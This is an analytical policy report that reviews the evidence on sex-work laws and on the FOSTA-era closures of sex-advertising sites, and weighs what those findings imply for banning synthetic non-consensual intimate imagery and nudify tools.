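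Graham Ellison of Queen's University Belfast led the review, for which his team analysed adverts, surveyed 199 sex workers and 193 Northern Irish clients online, and interviewed police officers and 13 sex workers. The Northern Ireland Department of Justice's *Report published on impact of sex purchase offence* (2019) summarises the results. Between June 2015 and December 2018, police made 15 arrests for buying sex, and courts convicted two people. The number of people advertising online rose from 3,351 before the ban to 3,973 after it, while the number doing street sex work fell from about 20 to fewer than ten. The team concluded that the law had minimal effect on demand. Because they found no sign that demand had fallen, they could not determine how the ban might have affected trafficking.

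Before the ban, only 20% of men who bought sex said they would stop if it became a crime. Afterwards, 53% said the law had made no difference to them. The Department described the law's deterrent effect as "limited", in an assessment that the website Melon Farmers reposted. Sex workers reported a surge in business, which they put down to publicity about the law. The review could not attribute any rise in crime against sex workers to the ban, but it found that they were more afraid of crime and felt more marginalised and stigmatised.

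### Another reading of the same data

Campaigners for client criminalisation criticised the review, and some of their points are correct. The group Nordic Model Now published both main critiques, Fein and Fisher's *Response to the Queen's University Belfast review* (2019) and Smith's *A Reanalysis of the Equality Model in Northern Ireland* (2024). The table shows the disputed figures.

| Measure | Before the ban | After the ban | Problem with the comparison |
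|---|---|---|---|
| Total adverts on Escort Ireland, the leading site | Baseline | 5% more | The later period was 5% longer |
| People advertising online | 3,351 | 3,973 | The longer period explains only part of the rise |
| Sex workers advertising each day | 300–350 | 308 | Only the earlier figure allows for inactive adverts |
| Average adverts each day, all sites | 772 | 308 | Several sites had closed in between |
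| Street sex workers | About 20 | Fewer than 10 | The numbers are very small |

Smith points out that the review compared adverts from the 1,246 days before the ban with adverts from the 1,309 days after it. The second period is 5% longer, which accounts for the whole 5% rise that newspapers widely reported as proof that the ban had backfired.

The apparent stability in daily numbers is also doubtful. In 2014 researchers counted an average of 772 adverts a day. They judged that on many sites only about a third came from active sex workers, so they reduced their estimate to between 300 and 350 people. The 2019 team instead treated 308 adverts as 308 people. Of those adverts, 67 came from Escort Ireland's records. Dividing the site's 173,460 adverts by the number of days from 2012 to 2018 gives almost the same number, so this part of the "after" figure seems to be an average that includes three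 years before the ban.

Smith errs in the other direction by concluding from the two raw counts that the trade shrank by 60%. Sites that carried 38% of the adverts in 2014 were no longer available by 2019, and their users may have moved elsewhere. On one surviving site, researchers counted only recent profiles in 2014 but all profiles in 2019. Smith also reports that the rate of adverts fell by 28.5% between 2014 and 2017, but the number of women on Escort Ireland rose again in 2018. The data are too inconsistent to show whether the trade grew or shrank.

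The survey of clients has a similar weakness. The figure of 53% excludes men who skipped the question. Smith puts the share at about 35% with them included, but this assumes the law affected all of them. If they had all carried on as before, the share would be about 70%, so the survey is consistent with anything from about 35% to 70%. It also recorded what men said about their behaviour, which may differ from what they did.

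Both sides had a stake in the result. Ellison had opposed the ban before it passed, as had the police and the Department, according to Fein and Fisher. The company behind Escort Ireland supplied data and helped publicise the survey of sex workers, so people doing well from online work were probably more likely to answer. The critics write for a group that campaigns for such bans, but Smith's corrections to the arithmetic are right.

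The critics' most important argument is that Northern Ireland hardly tried the policy. Fein and Fisher note that the police set up no specialist unit and the promised services to help people leave prostitution never appeared. Both men convicted had publicly propositioned women who did not sell sex. Clients also ran little risk of arrest. As a rough estimate, if the 308 daily advertisers had each seen just one client a day, there would have been about 400,000 purchases in the period, or one arrest for every 27,000.

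But enforcement may have been low because the offence is hard to prove. An officer told the review that police had to establish physical presence, sexual touching and payment or a promise of payment, usually with no witness except two people who had both agreed to the deal. The Assembly later amended the offence to clear up an ambiguity, according to the explanatory note *Amendment relating to the offence of paying for the sexual services*. If police cannot easily enforce a ban, a government should expect weak enforcement when choosing the law. Supporters who blame every disappointing result on weak enforcement also need to say how much enforcement a fair test would require.

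Exploitation continued under the ban. In October 2026 a court sentenced two people in the Northern Irish police's largest trafficking investigation, which had found 27 brothels, according to 4ni's *Man And Woman Sentenced Over PSNI's Largest Human Trafficking Probe* (2026). *Sexual Exploitation* (2026), by the Christian campaign group CARE, cites BBC research that found more than 500 women advertised each day. Neither figure shows whether exploitation rose or fell, since a big investigation uncovers cases that previously went unnoticed. Running an advertising site remains legal, but an all-party group in the Assembly wants to ban such sites, as Evangelicals Now's *Time to ban pimping websites says inquiry* (2026) reports.

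### Licensing in the Netherlands

In October 2000 the Netherlands lifted its ban on brothels and let municipalities license them, while increasing the penalties for coercion and for exploiting minors. The official evaluation, *Prostitution in the Netherlands since the lifting of the brothel ban* (Daalder, 2007), combined a survey of 385 municipalities with interviews of 354 sex workers and 49 owners in the licensed sector. Researchers also spoke to about 190 people for a separate study of the unlicensed sector.

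Licensing can produce a two-tier market. Some businesses and workers meet the conditions and accept inspections. Others continue without a licence because they can't meet the conditions, for example if they lack a residence permit, or because they want to stay anonymous or avoid tax. People working illegally in this second tier have more to fear from reporting abuse. Police tend to look in licensed premises because those are easy to find.

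In the Netherlands, police spent much of their time inspecting licensed businesses, which left less for investigating exploitation elsewhere. Owners felt that holding a licence brought more inspections than operating without one, which made them less willing to follow the rules. Escort agencies could move to towns that did not require a licence, and some couples clubs and saunas avoided licensing because they did not officially offer prostitution.

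However, the evaluation did not find a large underground trade. Licensed brothels far outnumbered unlicensed brothels at fixed addresses, and in the regions studied closely, strict enforcement did not seem to have pushed business into the unlicensed sector nearby. Fewer foreign women were working without papers. Some may have left the country or the trade, and others may have moved somewhere the researchers could not see. Daalder thought trafficking had probably become harder, but reported that the number of sex workers with pimps did not seem to have fallen.

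A licence did not guarantee good conditions either. Of the sex workers interviewed in licensed businesses, 8% said they had started under some form of coercion. Owners often controlled the work as an employer would but treated the workers as self-employed, so a woman who fell ill bore the whole cost. Sex workers' emotional well-being was worse than in 2001, and they used more sedatives. The evaluation could not isolate the law's effect, however, because it had no proper baseline or comparison group. Demand had fallen, for instance, but Daalder thought the economic downturn and the growth of the internet were more likely causes than the law.

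Some of these problems have persisted. *The Dutch Sex Work Sector* (Bleeker and van den Braak, 2021) still describes policy differences between municipalities. *Justice ministry programme failed sex workers, report finds* (Dutch News, May 2026) covers the end of a joint project between the justice ministry and a sexual health foundation. The foundation's advice centre found that businesses still routinely broke rules meant to protect sex workers' autonomy and privacy.

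### Registration in Germany

Germany went further in 2017, requiring sex workers to register and businesses to hold permits. For the official evaluation, published in June 2025, researchers surveyed about 2,300 sex workers and 800 officials, according to the city government of Bremen (Rathaus Bremen, 2025). They also surveyed 3,470 clients, according to slides from DSTIG (2025), a German sexual health society. The surveys were anonymous, and sex workers could answer on paper and return the form for free, which should have helped reach people who distrust the authorities.

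Registration figures don't measure how many sex workers remain unregistered. Thüringer Landesamt für Statistik's *Steigende Zahl der angemeldeten Prostituierten zum Jahresende 2024 in Thüringen* (2025) reports that 242 people in the state of Thuringia held a valid registration at the end of 2024, down from 384 at the end of 2019. The number had dropped to 84 in 2022, after the pandemic. Cho and colleagues cite an older estimate of 150,000 sex workers in Germany. If they were spread evenly by population, Thuringia would have almost 4,000. The estimate is crude and sex work is concentrated in big cities, so the true gap is probably smaller, but it is hard to believe that 242 people are the whole trade.

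Doña Carmen, a German sex workers' rights group, objects that favourable findings about registration leave out people who refused to register. This is a problem for any evaluation of a licensing system, because the people who registered and can rate the process are likely to be those who found it easiest to accept.

### The law as written and as enforced

Studies of sex-work law need to distinguish a statute from its enforcement, because the two can change in opposite directions. Before 2000, Dutch law banned brothels but the authorities largely tolerated them. After legalisation, inspections became stricter, and owners and sex workers felt that the rules had tightened. A dataset that classifies countries by their statutes would record the same change as a liberalisation.

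Bans on buying sex have the opposite problem. Swedish police issued only ten fines in 1999, and Northern Ireland's ban led to 15 arrests, so studies of those periods mostly measured the effect of announcing a ban. An announcement may frighten some clients away and make sex workers feel more stigmatised, but its effects are weak evidence of what a well-funded police campaign would do. Such a campaign might deter more clients, but it might also bring more of the patrols and raids that Platt and colleagues associated with violence against sex workers.

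Full criminalisation varies just as much in practice, from routine arrests to almost no enforcement. In Rhode Island, the court ruling that publicised the gap in the law probably mattered more than the statute that had created it. Decriminalisation can also be incomplete. New Zealand's reform excludes some migrants, so a sex worker there who risks losing her visa has as much reason to avoid the police as one in a country that bans the trade.

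## What happened when sex-advertising sites were closed

Sweden, Germany and New Zealand wrote their laws for people who sell sex, buy it or run brothels. In 2018 the United States instead acted against the firms that connected sellers and buyers. Within three weeks it had a new law and had lost its two largest sites for advertising paid sex. Prostitution was already illegal in nearly the whole country, so the main change was in how sex workers and clients could find each other.

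### Two closures and a law

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects American websites from most liability for what their users post. Judges relied on it to dismiss lawsuits against Backpage, a classified-advertising site, by people whom traffickers had sold through the site. A Senate subcommittee then investigated Backpage. *A Critical Analysis of the Enactment of the Allow States and Victims* (DeLacey, 2022) recounts the subcommittee's conclusion that Backpage had published advertisements after deleting words or images suggesting that someone was under age.

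Congress responded with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), often called FOSTA-SESTA because Congress merged a Senate bill, the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act, into it. The Act let victims sue, and states prosecute, websites that knowingly assist sex trafficking. It also created a federal crime, which the appeals judge Millett (2023) describes as running a website or similar service "with the intent to promote or facilitate the prostitution of another person". The basic offence does not require trafficking, so it covers sites where consenting adults advertise. The maximum sentence rises to 25 years if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or recklessly disregards the fact that the site contributes to sex trafficking.

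Congress passed FOSTA on 21 March 2018. Two days later the classified site Craigslist removed its American personal advertisements. The Justice Department seized Backpage on 6 April, before FOSTA became law on 11 April, and prosecutors charged its operators under older laws on racketeering and money laundering. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concludes that these events came too close together for anyone to separate their effects on the market.

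Advertisers had moved once before. Craigslist closed its adult section in 2010 under pressure from 17 state attorneys general, and buyers and sellers switched to Backpage, which became the market leader.

### Where the advertisements went

The best evidence on the 2018 closures comes from Zeng, Smith and Danaher, in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, which *Management Science* published in 2022. Every American city lost both sites at about the same time, so no unaffected city was available for comparison. But some cities had used the sites much more than others. For 153 cities, Zeng and colleagues counted the monthly sex advertisements per 100,000 residents on the two sites before the closures. The counts averaged about 5,400 and ranged from about 430 to 37,000.

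If the closures affected crime, crime should have changed more in cities that had relied heavily on the two sites than in cities that had relied on them less. Comparing these changes, a method called difference-in-differences, assumes that crime in the cities would otherwise have followed similar trends. Zeng and colleagues found no sign that the trends were diverging in the months before the closures.

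Using this method, they estimated that by the seventh month, each advertisement lost from Backpage or Craigslist had led to 0.73 new ones on other sites. More than three-quarters of the increase went to sites outside the United States, and some American sites moved their registration abroad. Visits to the ten most popular sex-advertising sites dropped at first but returned to near their old level within six months. Switching was easy because the remaining sites looked much like the old ones and a Google search turned up nearly all of them.

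Zeng and colleagues then looked at crime. The table gives their estimates, with approximate 95% confidence intervals that follow from their published standard errors.

| Outcome | Estimated change due to the closures | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported sex-trafficking cases | −2.5% | −26% to +41% |
| Prostitution arrests | +5.7% | −1% to +13% |
| Killings of women | −1.6% | −19% to +26% |
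| Reported rapes | +2.0% | −3% to +8% |

None of the four estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. Zeng and colleagues call the results precise, which is a fair description of those for rape but not of those for trafficking or killings. They cite an earlier study that attributed a 10% to 17% fall in killings of women to Craigslist's arrival in American cities, probably because sex workers could screen clients and work indoors. Reversing that fall would raise such killings by 11% to 20%, and the data do not rule out a rise of that size.

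Displacement is a better explanation for this null result than advertising sites having no effect on violence or trafficking. Most of the advertising reappeared on other sites, so the closures caused little lasting change in the trade that could have affected crime. The study therefore can't show what would happen if a government removed nearly all such sites. It also counts crimes against everyone in a city, so the total could hide a rise in attacks on sex workers. And because it compares cities with one another, it would miss harm that fell equally on all of them, such as harm from a payment company's nationwide ban on sex workers.

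The law professor Eric Goldman draws a stronger conclusion from the results in *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One*. He also points out that the study leaves out male sex workers, financial and psychological harm, and lost speech. These criticisms are fair, but the wide interval for trafficking is consistent with a benefit as well as a harm.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that internet providers could block many sites at once, including foreign ones. In the research they cite on film piracy and online drug markets, closing one or two large sites mostly moved the trade, while action against many sites or sellers sometimes reduced it. Goldman replies that blocking would only scatter the advertisements again. Nobody has tested either prediction on sex advertising. The number of sites a government acts against also matters for synthetic NCII, since other sites kept running after MrDeepfakes,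 a large forum for sexual deepfakes, closed.

### What the closures cost sex workers

A recovery in the number of advertisements does not mean that sex workers' incomes recovered. Someone who used to post once on Backpage may now have to post on several smaller sites, and GAO reports that spam and scams increased on the sites that remained.

*Anti-Trafficking in the Time of FOSTA/SESTA* (Musto, Fehrenbacher and colleagues, 2021) draws on 34 months of fieldwork in New York and Los Angeles, including interviews with 58 sex workers and trafficked people and 20 others, such as police officers and service providers. One woman, whom the paper calls Lily, had used Backpage to leave managed work and find her own clients. When the site closed, she ran out of money and took a job in a massage parlour, where she said she felt as if she were back in prison. Others said they could no longer screen clients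 online before meeting them, and some went back to working on the street.

Lily's story shows how closing a site can push someone into the kind of controlled work the policy was meant to prevent, but not how often this happens. Musto and colleagues recruited through sex-work venues, community groups and special courts, among other places. About half of the 58 participants were transgender, and most were migrants. The researchers were already critical of anti-trafficking policy.

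Majic, Ditmore and Li (2024) surveyed 440 American sex workers in early 2023 for *440 Sex Workers Cannot Be Wrong*. Of these, 344 had at some point lost access to an online platform. The paper reports that 88.4% of the 344 lost income as a result, but its detailed breakdown covers only the 269 who answered the question, of whom 227 (84%) reported a fall in income. Of the 228 people who answered a further question about whether their income had recovered, nearly a third said it had not.

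Of the 270 people who described the effects of losing access, 14% said their housing had become unstable and another 14% had lost contact with people who helped them check clients' references. About 9% said managers or pimps had approached them. Among 302 respondents who knew about FOSTA, 12% had started or gone back to street work in response to it.

Payment companies were a particular problem. Of 52 people who had lost a payment account and answered a question about their balance, 36 said the company had kept their money, and 22 of those had not got it back. Reason's *Deplatforming Doesn't Make Sex Work Safer* (2024) repeats the study's claim that almost 60% of respondents could not recover their money, but only this small group was asked.

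Majic and colleagues distributed the survey through sex workers' organisations and paid $20 for each response. They discarded most of the first 2,850 entries because of fraud. People who had lost accounts were probably more likely to take part, and the survey had no comparison group. Its questions covered losing access at any time and for any reason, so it can't show how much of the loss FOSTA caused. Hacking//Hustling, a sex worker-led group, surveyed 98 online workers and 38 mostly street-based workers and also reported harm, but its study has similar limits.

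### Legal sex workers in New Zealand

The closures also affected people whose work was legal. Tichenor (2020), in *'I've Never Been So Exploited'*, studied 24 sex workers in Auckland, interviewing 20 and observing four. Backpage had given them a cheap way to advertise, but American authorities seized its New Zealand subsidiary too. One local site then became dominant, raised its basic price from NZ$100 to NZ$160 a week, and threatened to remove workers who advertised anywhere else.

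Some of Tichenor's participants paid, and others went back to brothels or the street. One woman had earned four or five times as much through Backpage as on the street, and could rent a room instead of working in clients' cars. A worker who stayed independent said some clients cancelled because they were afraid of the American police, and others offered her "protection" now that Backpage was gone.

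Tichenor had worked as an intern at the New Zealand Prostitutes' Collective, all her participants had links to it, and seven were migrants working illegally. She studied the period soon after the closures, before other sites had had much time to compete, so some of the losses may have been temporary. Still, she identifies a harm that crime figures would miss, which is that the surviving site could use its market power against the workers who depended on it. New Zealand's law could not protect them from a decision made in the United States about an American company.

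### Why firms removed lawful content

Supporters described FOSTA as a narrow exception for sites that help traffickers, but firms reacted much more broadly. Craigslist removed ads from people seeking ordinary partners as well as from people selling sex. Reddit banned four forums that sex workers used, and Tumblr banned adult content in December 2018. Davisson and Alati (2024), in *Difficult to Just Exist*, report that social media sites closed sex workers' forums and either removed their accounts or hid them from other users without telling the owners. Much of the lost material was legal, including pornography and webcam work by adults.

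This is over-compliance, in which a firm that could be liable for some of its users' content also removes lawful content. The firm risks penalties if it leaves an illegal post online, while removing a lawful post mostly hurts the person who wrote it. Suppose a site earns one cent from each of 10,000 sexual posts, $100 in total, and one is an illegal advertisement that would cost the firm $1,000 in legal fees and penalties. If the firm can't cheaply tell which one, it saves money by deleting all 10,000, including 9,999 lawful posts. Checking each post properly might save the lawful ones, but DeLacey notes that critics warned new and small sites could not afford to do so.

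FOSTA's offence requires intent, so in principle the law protects a site that merely overlooks an advertisement. But a firm may have to pay lawyers to establish that it lacked intent, and its managers could not be sure how courts would read "promote" or "facilitate". Goldman, in *FOSTA Survives Constitutional Challenge*, describes a case in which a site owner argued that these words were too broad. The court rejected that argument in January 2021 because the rest of the offence limits their meaning, but firms had changed their rules long before then.

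Firms may also have had commercial reasons to drop sexual content, such as pleasing advertisers, so it is unclear how much of the removal FOSTA caused.

### Prosecutions and police work

GAO counted at least 11 federal criminal cases between 2014 and 2020 against people who ran sex-advertising platforms. By March 2021 prosecutors had used FOSTA's aggravated offence in only one, against the owner of CityXGuide. They had also charged the basic offence in a 2019 case, but the judge acquitted the defendant on that count. Officials told GAO that the law was new and that racketeering and money-laundering charges already worked well.

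One person had sued for $26 million under the new offence, and a court dismissed the case. GAO did not count lawsuits that relied only on FOSTA's change to Section 230. Goldman's blog follows several of those lawsuits, which have had mixed results.

CityXGuide had allegedly tried to take over Backpage's business. The Justice Department's *US v. Wilhan Martono (CityXGuide)* (2021) describes hundreds of thousands of prostitution advertisements on Martono's network of sites. Martono pleaded guilty in August 2021, after GAO's count. A judge later sentenced him to 97 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit more than $15 million (Secret Service, 2022). Gretta Goodwin, the GAO official responsible for the report, told the online magazine Filter that it might be premature to call the law useless after three years, though it had produced no wave of prosecutions.

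Police lost a useful source of evidence. The FBI reported in a 2019 document that its ability to find trafficking victims and perpetrators had fallen significantly after Backpage closed. Investigators knew the site well, and its operators generally responded to their legal requests. Operators of foreign sites may not respond, and a formal request through another government can take months or years. More of the trade also moved to social media and messaging apps, some of which encrypt or automatically delete messages. These are officials' assessments, and GAO gives no count of the victims police failed to find. They are still striking because the agencies that wanted Backpage closed had little reason to exaggerate the harm from closing it.

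### The case for closing Backpage anyway

The strongest defence of the Backpage seizure is that the company's victims were entitled to see it stopped and punished, even if other sites took its customers. A court would not acquit a dealer in stolen goods just because thieves could find another dealer. If the Senate subcommittee was right, Backpage took money for advertisements that sold children and edited them to attract less suspicion.

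Closing Backpage also brought money for victims. The government obtained $215 million in assets from the site's profits through a settlement, according to the Justice Department. People whom traffickers advertised on Backpage or CityXGuide could claim for their financial losses until 31 March 2026, according to the Office for Victims of Crime's *Compensation Is Available for Victims Trafficked Through Backpage.com and CityXGuide.com*. The Justice Department reports that Backpage, its owners and key executives were guilty of offences including money laundering and conspiring to facilitate unlawful commercial sex.

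Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposed FOSTA, reports that a jury convicted Backpage co-founder Michael Lacey of one money-laundering offence and could not agree on 84 other counts. The judge acquitted him of 50 of those counts and, in 2024, sentenced him to five years in prison for money laundering.

Even so, the argument for acting against Backpage is persuasive. Police cannot reasonably let a business keep selling trafficked children just because its records help them find victims. But prosecutors seized the site and its money under existing laws, so the argument gives less support to FOSTA, which also led firms to remove consenting adults. FOSTA's supporters can reply that Section 230 had blocked victims from suing, and that a federal prosecution does not replace those lawsuits. Congress could have met that objection with a narrower law that let victims sue sites that knowingly helped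 traffickers, without creating a new crime of facilitating prostitution between consenting adults.

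## Deciding which findings carry over to AI content

Even a sound finding about sex-work law carries over to AI content only if the mechanism that produced it also works there. Platt and colleagues, for example, found that police patrols push street workers into quieter, more dangerous places. This happens because sellers meet buyers in person and the police look for them. None of that applies when someone types a request into an image generator. A ban on nudify tools might fail for other reasons, but it would not put the people who run them in danger of assault.

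When a mechanism does carry over to AI content, the direction of its effect may carry over too, but the size does not. The share of sex advertisements that reappeared after Backpage and Craigslist closed depended on how easily advertisers could find other sites in 2018, so it does not predict how much deepfake trading would resume after forums closed.

A finding can't be carried over to AI content if nobody knows its mechanism. For example, if reported rapes fell in Rhode Island because paid sex substituted for rape, legal sexual AI content might conceivably have a similar effect, but if they fell because police had more time for other crimes, the finding wouldn't apply to AI content.

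### Six mechanisms from the sex-work evidence

| Mechanism | What it needs | Does it carry over to AI content? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation and physical danger | Sellers who meet clients in person while avoiding the police | Not to makers or users, who meet nobody. Indirectly to performers, if they lose online income and turn to in-person work |
| Fear of going to the police | A victim who could face penalties herself | Not to most people shown in synthetic NCII, who have broken no law. Yes for sex workers shown in it, where their work is illegal |
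| Displacement to less cooperative hosts | Other sites that offer the same thing and are easy to find | Yes, and probably more easily, because files and software move faster than people |
| Scale against substitution | A legal market that attracts new customers and also competes with the abusive one | Partly. Fiction can replace NCII for users who want sexual images in general, but not for those who want a particular person |
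| Over-compliance | Firms that risk penalties for leaving content up and lose little by deleting it | Yes. Consenting performers and makers of fiction lose lawful content |
| Stigma | People who blame or shun anyone linked to sex work | Yes. People blame victims of synthetic NCII too, and often have less sympathy for a victim who sells sex |

Many victims of NCII stay silent, but often for reasons other than the fear that keeps sex workers away from the police. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries for *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, and 30.9% of the victims had told nobody. In *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026), volunteers who tried to report a simulated case struggled to put the abuse into words. Prosecutors in Manhattan met victims who did not know that anyone could act against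 deepfake sites, as Greig (2026) reports in *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*.

Other victims go to the police and get no help. Ornelas (2026), in *How the AI Deepfake Boom is Outpacing Europe's Safeguards*, describes Julie, a journalist in Rio de Janeiro whose attackers used Grok to make fake nudes of her. Julie said the police acted as if she were overreacting because the pictures were fake. Decriminalizing sex work would help a sex worker who fears arrest, but Julie would benefit if the police treated what happened to her as a crime.

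The finding on displacement carries over more directly. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, found more posting of synthetic NCII on other sites after MrDeepfakes closed. One of those sites has no formal procedure for removing content, and its registration and hosting records point to Belize. When sex advertisements moved to new sites, consenting sex workers got back part of their living, but nobody whom the law should protect gains when a forum for fakes reopens elsewhere. This reduces the benefit of closing such a forum, and it may leave victims worse off if the new host ignores requests that the old one would have honoured.

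The balance between the scale and substitution effects is different for AI content because software produces it. In prostitution, a shortage of willing legal workers may limit substitution. Software removes that limit because it can produce as many fictional images as users ask for, but those images will not satisfy a user who wants pictures of a particular classmate. Mink and colleagues note that people make NCII with the same technology as other sexual AI content, so the scale effect could also arise when money spent on lawful generators improves abusive ones, even if no user moves between them. Cho and colleagues' data on trafficking can't show which effect would be larger.

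New Zealand's experience suggests that changing the law does not remove stigma quickly, since sex workers there still hid their job from doctors after decriminalisation. A ban on NCII probably won't stop people from blaming those shown in it either. Friends told Julie that she should have expected the attacks because she had posted pictures of herself. Laura, a British sex worker who found a faked picture of herself kissing a celebrity, was told much the same thing.

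### The argument from coercion

The case for decriminalising sex work depends on consent, so it does not justify tolerating nudify tools. Penalties push an adult who agrees to sell sex into danger, and removing those penalties protects her. The person shown in synthetic NCII has not agreed to anything, and a child cannot agree. All five models of sex-work law, including New Zealand's, forbid coerced sex and the involvement of minors.

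The clearest result from New Zealand is that sex workers felt better able to refuse a client, which supports this reading. Their consent covers one client on one occasion, and they can withdraw it. The person depicted in synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) has no chance to refuse.

The two cases also differ in whom the law punishes. When sex work is fully criminalised, police may arrest the women the law is meant to protect. The maker of synthetic NCII is usually not the person shown, so penalties for making it do not usually fall on the victim. Anyone who argues that criminal law hurts NCII victims would need to identify another way it does so.

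The argument from coercion removes one reason for tolerating NCII, but the case for a ban has to rest on the harm that NCII does. The comparison with rape concerns consent, so it doesn't show that a fake image is as grave as a rape or that courts should punish the two alike.

A good reason for a ban does not guarantee that enforcing it will help. Cambodia passed a trafficking law in 2008 that also criminalised most consensual sex work, and police crackdowns and brothel closures followed. According to research reviewed by Platt and colleagues, sex workers moved to streets, bars and private rooms, where they had less protection and less control over what clients did. A government that bans NCII can apply this lesson by defining the offence narrowly and considering how each enforcement method will affect the people shown.

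The sex-work evidence is therefore relevant to two other questions. The first is how to enforce a ban on NCII, since studies of closures and weakly enforced bans describe problems that any ban may face. The second is how to treat consenting performers and fictional characters. Comparisons between Sweden and New Zealand are more useful there, because no real person is depicted without consent.

### A service and an image

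Closing a brothel stops the paid sex there, but deleting a fake sexual image from one site leaves every other copy in place, and anyone who saved it can easily post it again. Preventing the first copy therefore matters more than a comparable step in the sex trade, and a victim may need help with removal for years after a court has punished the maker.

The depicted person is absent when someone makes the image, and may never learn of it. This changes what the police have to prove. Police in Northern Ireland struggled to prove purchases of sex because they rarely had a willing witness. With non-consensual intimate imagery, the picture is evidence, and a victim who knows about it has good reason to testify. Finding the maker may be harder. When Julie reported the fakes, X took them down, but many had come from bots or empty accounts that could not be traced.

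Nudify tools are software, so banning them does not endanger a worker the way enforcement endangers street sex workers. Operators risk financial loss and prison, but not assault by customers. One operator can also serve millions of users, so a successful prosecution could remove far more supply than the arrest of one sex worker, at least until a competitor takes over. Competitors have a large financial incentive to do so. Ornelas cites an estimate that the lifetime revenue of nudify apps exceeds $122 million.

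Sexual AI content can harm the real people it depicts. ISD's *Nonconsensual AI deepfakes are hurting adult content creators* (2026) explains the term "embodied harms", which covers physical and psychological effects such as a distorted view of one's own body. Security Affairs' *AI Deepfakes Used to Impersonate OnlyFans Creators in New Scam* reports that fans came to an adult creator's home after confusion over an AI copy of her, and that she sometimes feels unsafe leaving the house. This danger resembles the physical danger in sex work, but it comes from exposure, and fewer police patrols would not reduce it.

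### Objections to the parallel

People who regard all prostitution as violence would accept the argument against NCII and extend it, because they define consent more narrowly. If money can't buy real consent to sex, it presumably can't buy real consent to a sexual likeness, so an AI double of a performer who signed a contract would also be a product of coercion.

Supporters of prohibition have a harder time objecting to fiction, because nobody sells sex to produce a story about invented adults. They could argue that such material teaches men to feel entitled to women, though the research that Mink and colleagues reviewed has not established that pornography causes sexual violence. They could also point out that image generators probably learned from footage of real performers, which is a better objection to images than to text.

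Others doubt the parallel because coerced sex is an act done to someone's body, while an image is a form of speech. Artists and satirists often depict public figures without asking them. But even if a fake nude is treated as merely a false statement about someone, labeling it as fake may do little. Security Affairs describes three University of Bristol experiments in which most participants relied on deepfake content even after being told it was fake. A label also can't prevent humiliation, which does not require anyone to believe the picture.

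The objection is right that consent can't be the test for every depiction of a person, so a ban needs narrower terms, such as sexual images of identifiable people. It should also leave room for satire and invented characters. But rejecting the parallel with coerced sex doesn't support tolerating non-consensual intimate images based on sex-work evidence. If making an image is too different from a sexual act for the comparison with coercion to hold, it is also too different for the benefits of decriminalising sex work to carry over.

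### Performers as victims

Sex work and synthetic NCII overlap when people reuse performers' bodies or work without consent. *The shock of seeing your body used in deepfake porn* (Jessica Klein, MIT Technology Review, 2026) describes the case of Jennifer, a pseudonym, who made pornographic videos in her early twenties. In 2023 she ran a new professional photograph through a facial recognition program and found one of her old videos with someone else's face on it. She recognised the garish background. She finds it terrible to know that she is part of somebody else's abuse.

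Corey Silverstein, a lawyer for the adult industry, told Klein that identifiable bodies of real performers now appear less often in deepfakes. Makers alter the bodies, or software generates new ones. The software was almost certainly trained on performers' videos, but an individual performer can't prove that theirs were included.

Makers also copy performers. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined 34,440 downloadable image models labelled as celebrities, and 2,975 of them, about one in twelve, carried the tag "pornstar". Octavia Red, a performer who does not do anal scenes, told Klein she was sure fakes showed her doing them. Such a fake takes away her right to refuse particular acts, a right that New Zealand law gives sex workers. A swindler used a copy of another performer, Tanya Tate, to take $20,000 from a fan, and some men who had fallen for such copies blamed Tate.

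The law protects performers unevenly. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers identifiable individuals, so it may not protect a performer whose body appears in someone else's deepfake without a recognizable tattoo or scar. Copyright can help, but only the video's owner can enforce it, and Silverstein says that older contracts may let a publisher reuse footage with any technology invented later. The Act also gives websites 48 hours to remove nonconsensual intimate imagery after a complaint. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at Berkeley, warns that people could falsely report lawful pornography, which could lead websites to remove a performer's own work.

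Sex workers have further reasons to avoid the authorities. A colleague sent fake nudes to Kelly, a refugee in Turkey who had sold sex, and threatened to report Kelly to the authorities, which could have led to penalties from both the Turkish state and the international refugee system. Annie, a sex worker from Poland, had to move after an ex-girlfriend's fakes spread online, because the original photographs showed parts of their home and neighbourhood. Ornelas also reports that most platforms ask for identifying information before removing an image, which could expose a sex worker who complains. Ornelas, who works for the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance, drew on a small number of accounts, which show how these harms happen but not how often.

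A rule meant to prevent non-consensual intimate imagery can also put sex workers at risk of being identified. During negotiations over the European Union's Digital Services Act, one amendment would have required people who upload pornography to register a phone number. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Yigit Aydin, ESWA*, the sex workers' alliance objects that this would not stop abuse and could reveal who its members are. Germany's low registration figures suggest many sex workers avoid official lists.

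Ornelas says working online is still the safest option for many sex workers, and Salon (2026) quotes advocates who describe subscription sites as less risky and more predictable. Jennifer now sells sex in person, which she says is not necessarily safer, but she feels better able to manage the risks. If fakes or careless removals push other performers into in-person work, the findings about isolation and violence will then apply to them.

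## Banning non-consensual imagery and checking what the ban did

A ban on synthetic NCII can punish the person who makes, shares, or keeps an image, or the firm that supplies the tool. These are often different people in different countries, so two laws that are both called bans on deepfake pornography may have little in common. If a law bans only sharing, a man can legally make a fake nude of a colleague and keep it on his phone. A ban on tools doesn't affect images that already exist, while a ban on possession can apply to a teenager who saves a picture from a group chat.

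### What each country forbids

The table covers images of adults, since separate laws on child sexual abuse material deal with images of minors.

| Place | Making | Sharing | Possessing or viewing | Supplying the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal law) | No | Yes, since May 2025 | No | No, though Minnesota has passed its own ban |
| European Union | Only by professional users, under the AI Act | Left to national law, with an offence required everywhere by June 2027 | No EU rule | Yes, since 2 December 2026 |
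| England and Wales | Yes, since February 2026 | Yes, since January 2024 | No | Planned |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes, since October 2024 | Not under the 2024 law |
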